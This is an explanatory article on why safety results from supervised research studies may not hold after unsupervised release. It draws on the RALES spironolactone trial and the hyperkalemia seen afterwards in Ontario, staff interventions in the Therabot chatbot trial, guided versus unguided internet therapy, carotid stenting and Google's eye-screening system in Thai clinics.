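# Safety properties lost when research prototypes move to unsupervised deployment

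## Why a safe study does not guarantee a safe release

Developers often test a new health product on a limited number of people before they offer it to everyone. The product might be a drug, an implant, an online course for depression or a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. During the study, staff look after the participants. They may turn away people at high risk, phone those who stop responding and withdraw anyone who gets worse. If few participants come to harm, the team reports that the product was safe. Someone then has to decide whether it will stay safe without those staff, when anyone can use it.

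Without careful wording, it is easy to credit the product alone with a result that also depended on the staff.

### The basic terms

A research prototype is a version of a product that a research or development team builds and runs to test it before general release. Study conditions are everything the study adds around the prototype, such as staff, screening, reminders, payment, a fixed length and a version that stays the same throughout. Unsupervised deployment is use by the public or in routine practice, without study staff to read, check or correct what happens. Use can be unsupervised in this sense even when a professional is involved. For example, a family doctor who prescribes a drug has no trial protocol to follow, and nobody checks that the patient's blood tests happen.

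An adverse event is any harmful or unwanted occurrence during use, whether or not the product caused it. The definition leaves out cause because people who are ill have bad weeks even without the product, and the person recording an event usually can't tell whether the product caused it.

A safety property is a statement that a given harm stays below a given rate, for given users under given conditions. For example, a hypothetical study of an app might find that fewer than 1 in 100 adults without current suicidal thoughts need emergency care during eight weeks of use, with a nurse reading their messages every day. The study would have no data on how many would need emergency care without the nurse.

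Medical researchers have long made a similar distinction between a treatment's efficacy, which is its benefit under study conditions, and its effectiveness, which is its benefit in ordinary use. A pill can have high efficacy but low effectiveness because people forget to take it. Harms can also differ between a study and ordinary use, perhaps by more than benefits do, because preventing harm is a large part of the study staff's job.

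### What regulators ask of a medical device

In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) matches its demands to the risk of the device. The maker of a high-risk device, such as one that keeps a patient alive, must apply for premarket approval and demonstrate the device's safety and effectiveness independently. Devices of low to moderate risk can take an easier route, the 510(k). FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes this route as comparative, because the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010), the new device must have the same intended use as the old one, and either the same technology or a different technology that raises no new questions of safety and effectiveness. The Congressional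 Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2013) explains that makers usually need no clinical data for this. A draft guidance, FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions*, lists some exceptions, including cases where laboratory tests can't settle the question of equivalence. After sale, the maker must follow rules on manufacturing, labeling, surveillance, device tracking and the reporting of adverse events. It may also have to recall a device that is defective or breaks the rules, by correcting or removing it, as makers of some AI devices have done. The FDA puts serious and moderately serious recalls at under 2 percent of 510(k) devices a year, but a recall happens only after somebody has noticed a fault.

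So a cleared device may never have had a safety study in people. The spironolactone case is harder to blame on weak evidence, because the evidence was about as strong as any in medicine.

### Spironolactone in the RALES trial

Spironolactone is a cheap, old drug that blocks aldosterone, a hormone that helps the kidneys get rid of potassium. People with heart failure usually also take an ACE inhibitor, which lowers the body's production of aldosterone. Doctors knew before the trial began that the two drugs together can cause hyperkalemia, a buildup of potassium in the blood that, when severe, can disturb the heartbeat and kill.

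The trial was the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), named after a brand of the drug. In *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality* (1999), Pitt, Zannad and colleagues reported giving 822 patients with severe heart failure 25 mg of spironolactone a day and 841 others a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of 24 months, because the drug was clearly working. By then, 46 percent of the placebo group had died, against 35 percent of those on spironolactone. Serious hyperkalemia was "minimal" in both groups. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, a later review of heart failure treatment, gives the counts as 14 patients (2 percent) on the drug and 10 (1 percent) on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance.

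The investigators took precautions to keep that number low, which the drug's label describes in Pfizer's *14.1 Heart Failure*. They excluded anyone whose blood potassium was above 5.0 mEq/L, and anyone whose creatinine, a waste product that accumulates when the kidneys work poorly, was above 2.5 mg/dL or had recently risen by a quarter. They tested potassium and creatinine every four weeks for the first 12 weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year, and every six months after that. They reduced the dose to one tablet every other day for patients who tolerated the drug poorly. The average dose at the end was 26 mg.

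RALES supported roughly the claim that about 2 percent of patients get serious hyperkalemia over two years if they have severe heart failure, adequate kidney function and normal potassium, take about 25 mg of spironolactone a day, and have a blood test every few weeks at the start. In practice, doctors seem to have applied the result without all of these conditions.

### Ontario after publication

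Spironolactone was already on sale, so the "release" in this case was the publication of the trial in September 1999. In *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004), Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues linked prescription claims to hospital admissions for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario, Canada. They counted both in four-month intervals from 1994 to 2001. Their time-series analysis projected the trend from before the trial's publication and compared that projection with what happened afterwards.

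The main group in the study by Juurlink and colleagues was patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure. In this group, spironolactone prescriptions rose from 34 per 1,000 patients in 1994 to 149 per 1,000 by late 2001. Admissions for hyperkalemia rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000, and associated deaths from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000. For 2001 alone, the researchers estimated 560 more admissions (95 percent confidence interval 285 to 754) and 73 more deaths in hospital (27 to 120) than expected from the earlier trend.

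Part of the rise came before RALES. By 1999, according to Rosenfluh's *Spironolacton und Hyperkaliämiegefahr*, a Swiss medical publisher's summary of the study, admissions had risen to 4.0 per 1,000 and deaths to 0.7, while prescribing had stayed flat. Measured from 4.0, which is the fairer baseline, admissions still nearly tripled to 11.0 in about two years.

A rough calculation suggests that the harm was much more common than in the trial. The group held about 32,000 patients by the end of 2001, so the jump in prescribing put roughly 3,800 more of them on spironolactone. If the drug caused all 560 extra admissions, that is about one a year for every seven extra users, compared with one patient in 60 over two years in RALES. The estimate is crude, since patients came on and off the drug and other treatments were changing too, but the gap would still be large even if the estimate were several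 times too high.

This was an observational study, so it can't prove that spironolactone was responsible. Doctors were also prescribing more beta-blockers, which can raise potassium, and McMurray and O'Meara, who wrote the editorial published with the study, thought this had contributed. Some of the patients who died with hyperkalemia may have died of something else. But adjusting for trends in other drugs hardly changed the result, and the trend changed abruptly after publication. The records also left out sudden deaths at home and in emergency departments, so the true number of deaths may have been higher.

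Deaths from all causes did not fall significantly either, but this does not show that the drug's benefit had vanished. Only about 12 in every 100 patients in the group were additional users. Even if the drug cut their risk of death by the full 30 percent seen in RALES, deaths in the whole group would have dropped by less than 4 percent, which is easy to miss.

### Which study conditions had gone

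*Appropriateness of Spironolactone Prescribing in Heart Failure Patients* (Ko, Juurlink and colleagues, 2006) examined 9,165 people admitted to Ontario hospitals with heart failure between 1999 and 2001. Of these, 1,502 left hospital with a prescription for spironolactone. The table compares the study's findings with the trial's rules and patients.

| RALES | Ontario |
|---|---|
| Mean age 65; 27% women | Mean age 75; 50% women |
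| Nobody with potassium above 5.0 at entry | 18% of those prescribed the drug had been above 5 during their hospital stay |
| Limits on other drugs that raise potassium | 23% of those prescribed the drug also went home on potassium supplements |
| Nobody with creatinine above 2.5 mg/dL | 8% above 2.5 mg/dL; 17% with stage IV or V kidney disease |

The supplements are the most startling item, since they add potassium to patients whose drugs already limit its excretion. Ko and colleagues also found that 53 percent of patients had stage III kidney disease, but the median RALES patient had kidney function in that range too. The difference lies in the patients with stage IV and V disease.

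Dose probably explains less of the excess. Juurlink and colleagues listed excessive doses as one possible reason, but the median dose in Ontario after publication was 25 mg, the same as in the trial.

The Ontario researchers also suspected that blood testing had lapsed. They had linked prescriptions to admissions but not to laboratory results, so this is an inference. Evidence from elsewhere makes it plausible: HCPLive (2006) reported a study of spironolactone and hyperkalemia in which only two thirds of patients had their potassium and creatinine tested at all.

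Some of the Ontario patients may have had a kind of heart failure that RALES did not study. RALES enrolled people whose hearts pumped out no more than 35 percent of their blood with each beat. Most of the Ontario patients had hearts that pumped adequately but filled poorly, according to CNGE's *Appliquer les données de la science dans la pratique est parfois délicat*, a commentary by the French college of general practice teachers. It is still unclear whether spironolactone helps such people. In SPIRIT-HF, a trial of 730 patients whose pumping was normal or only mildly reduced, the investigators found no significant benefit and more hospitalizations, as the American College of Cardiology's *Study Finds No Significant Benefit of Spironolactone in HFpEF or HFmrEF* (2026) reported. The trial lost its funding with about half the planned patients enrolled, PACE-CME noted, so it can't rule out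 a benefit. Ontario's doctors were still accepting the drug's risk for these patients without any evidence from RALES that it would help them.

### Scotland, where the testing continued

If missing blood tests caused much of the harm, patients should have fared better where testing continued. Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010) believed it had continued in their own region, Tayside, a part of Scotland with about 400,000 patients. In *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, they linked the region's prescriptions, admissions and blood results.

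Tayside's doctors prescribed the drug far more often than Ontario's. Among patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure, use rose from 19.8 per 100 in early 1999 to 70.1 per 100 by late 2001, when the comparable figure for Ontario was 14.9. Admissions for hyperkalemia stayed rare in Tayside, with three in the first quarter of 1995 and two in the last quarter of 2001. In the heart failure group, the rate of outpatient potassium readings above 6 mmol/l fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100 patients.

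Potassium testing had kept pace with spironolactone prescribing. Between the first half of 1999 and the second half of 2001, the number of people on the drug doubled from 1,018 to 2,067, and the number of potassium tests among them doubled from 5,246 to 10,534. Patients averaged about five tests every six months in both periods, which at least matches the RALES schedule for a patient's first half-year and is well above its schedule for later years. The sickest patients probably account for a good share of the tests.

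The tests also led to changes in treatment. Of the 578 patients who had a potassium reading above 6 mmol/l between 1995 and 2001, 78 percent stopped the drug and another 6 percent took a lower dose. Mild hyperkalemia became more common over the period but severe hyperkalemia did not, as would be expected if doctors were catching the problem early.

Doctors in Tayside had not kept to the trial's exclusion criteria, the rules that keep certain people out of a study. Among the heart failure patients who developed hyperkalemia, 76 percent had an earlier creatinine reading above 220 μmol/l, almost exactly the cutoff for exclusion from RALES. Severe harm did not rise, and monitoring had continued even though the exclusion criteria had lapsed. This suggests that monitoring was the condition that mattered most, though the evidence comes from one region.

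One response on the BMJ's page for *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (2010) objected that Wei and colleagues had included younger patients, who are at lower risk, and had not adjusted for other differences. Both points are fair. It also noted that the health service paid family doctors for taking these measurements from April 2004, so the rise in testing might have had nothing to do with spironolactone. That could explain the later figures, but not the doubling by 2001. More fundamentally, nobody has matching test counts for Ontario, so the claim that Scottish doctors monitored better than Canadian ones is likely but unproven.

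### Trial participants and similar patients outside trials

Despite what happened in Ontario, a large review suggests that trials are not generally a poor guide to ordinary practice. *Outcomes of patients who participate in randomized controlled trials* (2008), by Vist, Bryant and colleagues, was published by Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. It gathered comparisons between people treated inside trials and similar people who got similar treatment outside them, covering 86,640 patients inside and 57,205 outside. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, 85 of 98 comparisons showed no significant difference. Trial patients did better in eight and worse in five. Results were much the same for outcomes measured on a scale.

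This fits the Ontario result because the review looked for comparisons between similar patients receiving similar treatment, to isolate the effect of being in a trial. The Ontario patients were older and sicker than those in RALES, and only the tablet was the same. Treatment in RALES also included blood tests, dose rules and limits on other drugs. Enrolling in a trial doesn't seem to protect anyone by itself. The protection comes from specific things the trial does, many of which a clinic can do too.

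The review could have missed uncommon harms. An earlier version, described in *Systematic review to determine whether participation in a trial influences outcome* (Vist, Hagen and colleagues, 2005), compared the main outcome of each study, along with deaths where the study reported them. A main outcome is usually the benefit the researchers hoped for. An uncommon harm could nearly triple, as hyperkalemia admissions did in Ontario when they rose from 4 to 11 per 1,000, without noticeably changing the main outcome. Many of the comparisons were also small, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the outcomes were equal.

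A newer overview, *Benefits of Participation in Clinical Trials* (Bouzalmate-Hajjaj, Massó Guijarro and colleagues, 2022), found a slight advantage for trial participants. Across six reviews, about 19 percent of comparisons favored participants, 10 percent favored non-participants and 72 percent showed no significant difference. Bouzalmate-Hajjaj and colleagues suggested that extra staff and closer surveillance might explain the advantage, but warned that differences in patients and treatments could also explain it. If they are right about the staff, a product could lose that advantage on release.

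A reviewer deciding whether a safety result will hold after release should ask:

- What did the study staff do that kept people safe, and who will do it now?
- Whom did the study keep out, and will those people use the product?
- How common could a serious harm be without the study having seen a single case?
- How will people use the product when nobody reminds them, limits them or tells them to stop?
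- Is the released version the one that the team tested?
- If harm does appear, who will notice, and what can they do about it?

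## Count what the staff did during the study

Studies seldom list all the staff work behind a safety result, so a reviewer usually has to compile the list. The simplest method is to follow one participant from recruitment to the last follow-up and write down everything the staff did for them. The protocol describes the planned work, but unplanned work, such as a phone call to someone who had mentioned suicide, may appear only in the staff's logs or in a sentence near the end of the results.

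| Task | What to count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages or test results | Items read, share of all items, delay before reading | Messages or tests |
| Contacting participants | Calls and messages, with the reason for each | People, or weeks of use |
| Correcting output | Bad outputs found, and how many the user had already seen | Outputs |
| Training and approving operators | Supervised procedures, applicants turned down | Operators |
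| Preparing what goes into the product | Photographs retaken, forms completed for the user | Inputs |
| Fixing faults | Repairs, outages, changes to the product | Weeks of use |

Much of this work is routine, such as reading the day's messages. The rest is staff interventions, when someone running the study stepped in to protect a participant or correct the product. A reviewer can use the routine work to estimate the cost of continuing supervision after release, and the interventions to get a first idea of what could go wrong without it.

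The rate of interventions is their number divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use during which harm could have occurred. Exposure can be measured in people, sessions, hours or months, and the best choice depends on how the problem arises. A chatbot can give bad advice in any reply, so it makes sense to count bad advice per reply. Suicidal thoughts depend more on the person and the passage of time, so person-weeks suit them better.

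It also matters when staff read the replies. Someone who checks a reply before the user sees it can block it, while someone who reads it an hour later can only try to repair the damage. If researchers read the replies only after the study has ended, they measure the product's behavior without changing it. In *Safety and User Experience*, a 2025 trial of a version of the Woebot chatbot that generated some of its own text, researchers checked all the generated text after the trial and found no failures of the technical guardrails they had defined in advance. Such a result carries over to unsupervised use more easily than one from a study whose readers corrected replies as they went.

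Repairs are easy to overlook because they leave the product looking better than it was. The team behind Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, reviewed transcripts to find replies that needed fixing. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which the developers refined their chatbot between three successive groups of users.

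### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a chatbot for people with mental health problems, developed at Dartmouth College since 2019. It uses large language models to generate each reply instead of choosing it from a script. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published a randomized trial of Therabot in NEJM AI in March 2025. The trial is a useful example because they reported how often staff stepped in.

The researchers recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. All had symptoms of major depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks to talk to it, and they could still use it without prompts for another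 four weeks. The waiting-list group got access after that.

Outside the paper itself, National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the fullest account of the results. Among the participants, 142 had depression, 116 had anxiety and 89 were at risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one problem.

- Depression: scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list after four weeks, and by 7.93 and 4.22 after eight.
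- Anxiety: Therabot users improved more, by 0.84 standard deviations after four weeks (95 percent confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.79 after eight (0.32 to 1.26).
- Weight concerns, in the eating disorder group: the advantage was 0.82 standard deviations after four weeks (0.26 to 1.37) and 0.63 after eight (0.07 to 1.18).

These are large effects for four weeks of treatment, and only seven people left the study. But participants rated their own symptoms, as Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* notes, and knew whether they had the chatbot. Dartmouth publicized an average drop of 51 percent in depressive symptoms, but people on the waiting list also improved, so a good part of that drop would probably have happened anyway. The difference between the groups, about 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight, is the combined effect of the chatbot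 and its staff.

Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies, but only after it had sent them. If a reply was inappropriate, staff contacted the participant to correct it. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct bad replies, such as medical advice.

Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed studies of 21 chatbots and judged Therabot's human oversight the most rigorous. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot, and only the Therabot and Woebot trials had a formal process for recording adverse events. If nobody reads the messages, a study will report no interventions however badly the chatbot behaves, so a reviewer who finds zero interventions should first check that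 someone was monitoring the messages.

At least one later paper omits the 28 interventions. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a 2026 pilot of another therapy chatbot, cites the Therabot trial as having had no adverse events. Olisaeloka and colleagues count the inappropriate medical advice in the same trial as adverse events. The two papers probably define the term differently, since none of the 21 studies in the Olisaeloka review defined an adverse event for this type of chatbot. Under the broad definition used here, all 13 bad replies count as adverse events.

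### Turning 28 interventions into a rate

Dividing 28 interventions by 106 people gives about 26 per 100 users. If that rate held in a release to 100,000 people, situations where a trained person would have stepped in would arise about 26,000 times over eight weeks, or about 470 times a day.

The rate per message looks very different. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that 95 percent of the Therabot group used the chatbot, sending an average of 260 messages and spending an average of 6.18 hours on it. That comes to a total of roughly 26,000 messages and 620 hours. The center says these averages cover four weeks, but at least one person used Therabot on 60 different days, so the averages must include the later weeks too.

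| Exposure | All 28 interventions | 15 for safety | 13 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 people | 26 per 100 | 14 per 100 | 12 per 100 |
| About 26,000 messages | 1.1 per 1,000 | 0.6 per 1,000 | 0.5 per 1,000 |
| About 620 hours | 4.5 per 100 | 2.4 per 100 | 2.1 per 100 |

Staff had to correct Therabot once for every eight users. A developer could also truthfully say that 99.95 percent of its replies needed no correction, assuming one reply per message. The per-user figure is more useful for deciding whether to release the product, because people use it for weeks and the small risk in each message adds up.

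The low correction rate may also reflect a high threshold for contacting people. Jacobson, the trial's senior author, said that in tests of earlier versions more than 90 percent of replies were consistent with good therapeutic practice, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. If even 1 percent of the trial's replies had fallen short of that standard, that would have been about 260 replies, but staff corrected 13. Either the chatbot had improved a great deal, staff let minor lapses pass, or both. A reviewer should ask what rule staff used to decide when to contact someone.

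In the pilot by Graupensperger and colleagues, software scanned every conversation and alerted clinicians to possible danger, and the clinicians reviewed each alert within two hours. Over two weeks, 10 of 125 users (8%) set off an alert. One had mentioned death in connection with panic attacks, and others had described ordinary conflicts with people they knew. The staff did 10 reviews and made no safety calls, because none of these users turned out to need one. Reporting only the calls would leave out the reviews, while treating every alert as a near miss would exaggerate the danger. The team had also screened out anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, which must have helped keep the number of calls down.

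### How uncertain the rate is

A second trial of 106 similar people would probably produce a different number of interventions from the 28 in this one. If interventions happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the exact 95 percent confidence interval for a count of 28 is 18.6 to 40.5. That is 18 to 38 interventions per 100 users, or roughly 18,000 to 38,000 per 100,000. For the 15 safety interventions alone, the interval is 8 to 23 per 100 users.

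The true uncertainty is probably larger, because interventions are unlikely to be independent. Someone who is thinking about suicide may mention it several times. Heavy users also give the chatbot more chances to go wrong, and use of Therabot ranged from a single message to 1,557. The heaviest user sent about 6 percent of all the messages in the trial.

Suppose each affected person needed four interventions, so that all 28 came from seven people. The trial would then have observed seven independent events. If each affected person accounts for *k* interventions, the standard error of the total grows by a factor of √*k*. With *k* = 4 it doubles, and the interval widens to about 7 to 46 interventions per 100 users.

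Clustering also changes what the rate means. In this example only 7 percent of users needed help, though "26 interventions per 100 users" could be read as saying that about a quarter did. A product that puts a quarter of its users at modest risk calls for different precautions from one that puts 7 percent at repeated risk. The reviewer therefore needs both the number of interventions and the number of different users who needed them.

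### What Therabot might do without staff

The trial is good evidence that people with these symptoms improve over eight weeks when they use Therabot and trained staff read its replies. It provides much less evidence about Therabot alone, since nobody in the trial used it that way.

The intervention rate does not fill this gap, because an intervention may not have prevented a harm. In some of the 15 safety cases, the participant might have been fine without staff stepping in. Therabot's crisis-detection software, which offered the user a button to call 911 or a suicide hotline, might sometimes have been enough. In the worst case, every intervention prevented a serious harm.

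One way to handle this is to multiply the intervention rate by the chance that a problem would have led to serious harm if nobody had acted. With 14 safety interventions per 100 users, a chance of 1 in 10 gives 1,400 serious harms per 100,000 users, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 gives 14. The trial data don't show which is closer, because staff acted every time they saw a problem. A panel of clinicians could read the 28 cases and estimate the chance for each, preferably without knowing what the staff had done. Their estimate would still leave out any harm that the staff missed.

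Heinz, the trial's first author, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health." He said the trial had shown that a study team must be able to intervene, possibly right away, when a participant is in danger or the software replies badly. He explained, in remarks quoted by the Geisel School of Medicine, that nobody can guarantee how a generative model will respond in a particular situation.

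In August 2026, more than a year after the results came out, Valley News (2026) reported that Therabot was still available only in approved studies and that Heinz couldn't say whether or when it would reach the market. Heinz and Jacobson have founded a company to release it eventually, with clinical standards for monitoring safety and outcomes, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

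Keeping the trial's level of supervision would be expensive but perhaps possible. At the trial's rate of use, 100,000 people would send about 25 million messages in eight weeks and receive about as many replies. If each reply takes 10 seconds to read, reading them all would take nearly 69,000 hours, or full-time work for about 215 people. Olisaeloka and colleagues think that reading everything is unlikely to scale, and suggest having software pick out conversations for people to check. A health service might still be able to afford one reader for every 465 users, but a cheap app probably could not.

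A Vermont law signed in June 2026 lets patients receive mental health advice written by AI only after a licensed professional has checked it, Valley News reported. Staff in the Therabot trial read replies only after they were sent, so the trial's arrangement would not meet that rule.

### Internet therapy with and without a helper

Researchers have tested removing human contact much more thoroughly in online courses of cognitive behavioral therapy, an older type of product. In a guided program, a therapist or coach contacts the user regularly, often with a short weekly message. An unguided program has similar lessons and exercises but no therapist or coach.

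*Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) pooled the individual records of 9,751 participants from 39 trials. At the end of treatment, programs guided by a helper had lowered depression scores by 0.8 points more than unguided ones, on the same 27-point scale that the Therabot trial used. This difference was small for people with mild symptoms and larger for those with moderate or severe depression. It was no longer clear after six or twelve months.

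The effect on dropout is bigger. *Computer-based psychological treatments for depression* (Richards and Richardson, 2012) found that about 74 percent of users dropped out of programs without support, compared with 28 percent with therapist support. These figures come from different trials of different programs, so therapist support may not explain the whole gap.

An average can hide people who got worse, and two other analyses of individual records looked for them. In programs guided by a helper, Ebert, Donkin and colleagues (2016) found that 3.4 percent of users got worse, against 7.6 percent of controls, who went without the program. In unguided programs, Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018) found that 5.8 percent of users got worse, against 9.1 percent of controls. Guided programs seem to protect users somewhat more, but the two analyses drew on different trials, and nobody randomized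 people between guided and unguided programs.

This is fairly reassuring about removing the helper from an online course, but it is weaker evidence about removing the staff from a chatbot trial. The lessons in an online course are fixed, so a helper has no improvised replies to catch. Also, "unguided" describes the treatment, and the study may still have staff who screen applicants and follow up with anyone who reports suicidal thoughts.

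### Carotid stenting and the training of operators

With many medical devices, such as carotid stents, the most important human work happens before the first patient arrives. A carotid stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed carotid artery, which carries blood through the neck to the brain. Stenting is meant to prevent strokes, but it can also cause one by dislodging material from the artery wall. In the older, transfemoral method, a doctor threads the stent up from the groin. In the newer, transcarotid method, a surgeon goes in through the neck and temporarily reverses the blood flow to keep debris away from the brain.

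*Effectiveness of Transcarotid vs Transfemoral Carotid Stenting for Stroke Prevention* (Columbo, Martinez-Camblor and colleagues, 2025) reports outcomes for more than 10,000 Medicare patients who received stents in routine practice between 2016 and 2019. *Procedural Risks of Carotid Intervention in 19,000 Patients* (Gaba, Halliday and colleagues, 2021) compares figures from the main trials with the records of 28 hospitals in seven countries. In the table, "symptoms" means a recent stroke or a similar warning event. The one- and three-year rates are for the transfemoral method.

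| Outcome after stenting | No symptoms | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke within 30 days, trials | 2.5–2.8% | 5.5–8.8% |
| Stroke within 1 year, routine practice | 6.1% | 12.1% |
| Stroke within 3 years, routine practice | 9.2% | 20.9% |
| Death around the procedure, trials | 0–0.1% | 0.4–2.8% |
| Death in hospital within 7 days, routine practice | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| Death within 3 years, routine practice | 26.2% | 30.9% |

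Three-year stroke rates were lower with the transcarotid method, at 5.1 percent for patients without symptoms and 16.6 percent for patients with them. Three-year death rates were 21.5 and 25.4 percent.

The 30-day and three-year figures aren't directly comparable, because older people have strokes and die for many reasons over three years. Deaths around the procedure make a fairer comparison. Across the trials Gaba and colleagues list, 1 of 1,869 stented patients without symptoms died, compared with 18 of 2,470 in the routine records. Among patients with symptoms, 27 of 2,612 died in the trials and 10 of 307 in the routine records, about three times the rate. The routine count stopped after seven days and left out deaths outside hospital, so if anything it was too low.

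Columbo and colleagues also concluded that strokes and deaths were more common in their data than in many trials, and they pointed to the trials' supervision of operators. To take part, doctors had to pass a rigorous evaluation and have done enough procedures. Many first had to perform several while an experienced colleague watched. But the patients also differed. Gaba and colleagues think hospitals chose stents for sicker patients, and 45 percent of the stented patients in their study had heart disease caused by narrowed arteries. We can't tell from either study how much of the gap is due to the operators.

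Operator experience may matter more for the older, transfemoral method than for the transcarotid one. Columbo and colleagues note that in early data on the transcarotid method, new and experienced operators had similarly low stroke rates, which was not true of the transfemoral method. If experience does matter more for the transfemoral method, a reviewer should worry more about losing the trials' training requirements when that method is used.

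Routine practice in those years also had some supervision. From 2005, Medicare paid for carotid stenting only if operators met certain standards, though these were looser than the trials'. It dropped them in October 2023 and left oversight to each hospital. The data end in 2019, so they can't show what happened after that change.

### Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Staff can also protect a product from bad input. Google developed a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. In laboratory tests, it performed about as well as specialists. Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

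In the first six months, the nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 21 percent as too poor to grade. Its designers had made it strict to avoid wrong diagnoses. But few clinics had a room that staff could darken, and nurses had little time to retake photographs. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong with the picture. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads and held up the queue. A laboratory test on good photographs could not have revealed these problems, because other people had already done the work of getting the photographs right.

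That was an early version of the system, and its problems were not permanent. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) tested the system on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national program. It detected 91 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85 percent for retina specialists, and was equally good at clearing healthy patients. Specialists still read the photographs alongside the system, so the study supports using it with that backup.

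## Compare the people studied with the people who will use it

Staff also influence a study's safety result by deciding who can join. If they turn away the people most likely to be harmed, the study will record less harm even if the product does nothing to prevent it. Those people may still use the product after release, as happened with spironolactone in Ontario, so a reviewer needs to estimate how much their use could change the rate of harm.

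### How to read a recruitment flow chart

Most trial reports include a flow chart of how many people remained at each stage, from the first application to the last questionnaire. Two trials of an unguided online course for adults with suicidal thoughts show how much readers can learn from such a chart. The course has six weekly lessons based mainly on cognitive behavioral therapy. *Reducing Suicidal Ideation* (van Spijker, Majo and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial of the Dutch original, and *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking* (van Spijker, Werner-Seidler and colleagues, 2018) reports an Australian team's trial of an English version.

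| Stage | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the registration page | Not reported | 12,474 |
| Completed the screening questions | 1,268 | 3,645 |
| Met the entry criteria | 706 | 2,394 |
| Gave consent | 236 | 995 |
| Got a code from a crisis line | Not required | 446 |
| Entered the trial | 236 | 418 |
| Answered the questionnaire after six weeks | 215 | 226 |

The Dutch researchers accepted only people with mild to moderate suicidal thoughts and without severe depression. An automatic message referred the 562 people who didn't qualify, 44 percent of those screened, to other services. Another 470 people qualified but never joined. Most of them didn't return a consent form with fields for their own name and their family doctor's, possibly because they wanted to stay anonymous. So the exclusion criteria account for only about half of the people who applied but did not take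 part.

The course later became available through 113Online, a Dutch suicide prevention platform. Before applying the trial's result there, a reviewer would have to check whether the platform used the same cutoffs and asked users for the same personal details.

The Australian researchers set no upper limit on the severity of suicidal thoughts or depression, though they excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past month or had a history of psychotic disorder. The Dutch criteria would have excluded about half of their participants. But everyone who consented to the Australian trial also had to contact a telephone crisis line to get an identification code, which people using the course outside a trial would not have to do. More than half never got a code. Some gave up after being put on hold, and others had had bad experiences with such services.

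In the Australian study, 46 percent of participants had stopped answering questionnaires by the end of the course, and 66 percent had by the end of the year. Those who stopped had been more depressed and anxious at the start and had reported more suicidal behavior. Twenty-three of the 418 participants (5.5 percent) reported attempting suicide during the study. The true figure is probably higher, because the people at greatest risk were the most likely to stop answering. The researchers also could not find out whether anyone had died, because participants could remain anonymous.

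Some studies remove people as they become unwell. The protocol for a trial of a national mental health portal, *Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal*, excludes people at risk of suicide and withdraws anyone who reports suicidal thoughts at a follow-up. This may be the right way to treat them, but if the final analysis covers only the people who stayed, it will miss the harm that caused the others to leave. A reviewer should count these withdrawals as adverse events.

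### How often trials exclude people at risk of suicide

Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues (2025) report in *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* that between 60 and 90 percent of digital depression and anxiety trials exclude people for suicide risk. They cite two reviews for this range but don't say which figure comes from which review.

*Are Trials of Computerized Therapy Generalizable?* (Wilks, Zieve and colleagues, 2016), one of the two reviews, gives the more detailed figures. In that review, 33 percent of trials excluded people with current suicidal thoughts, plans or intent. About 70 percent excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts, for example in the past two weeks, and nearly 15 percent excluded people with a suicidal history, such as a past attempt. The other review, *A meta-analytic review of randomized clinical trials of online treatments for anxiety*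 (Bisby, Karin and colleagues, 2022), covers 140 trials. After all exclusions, those trials admitted on average 46 percent of the people who were interested.

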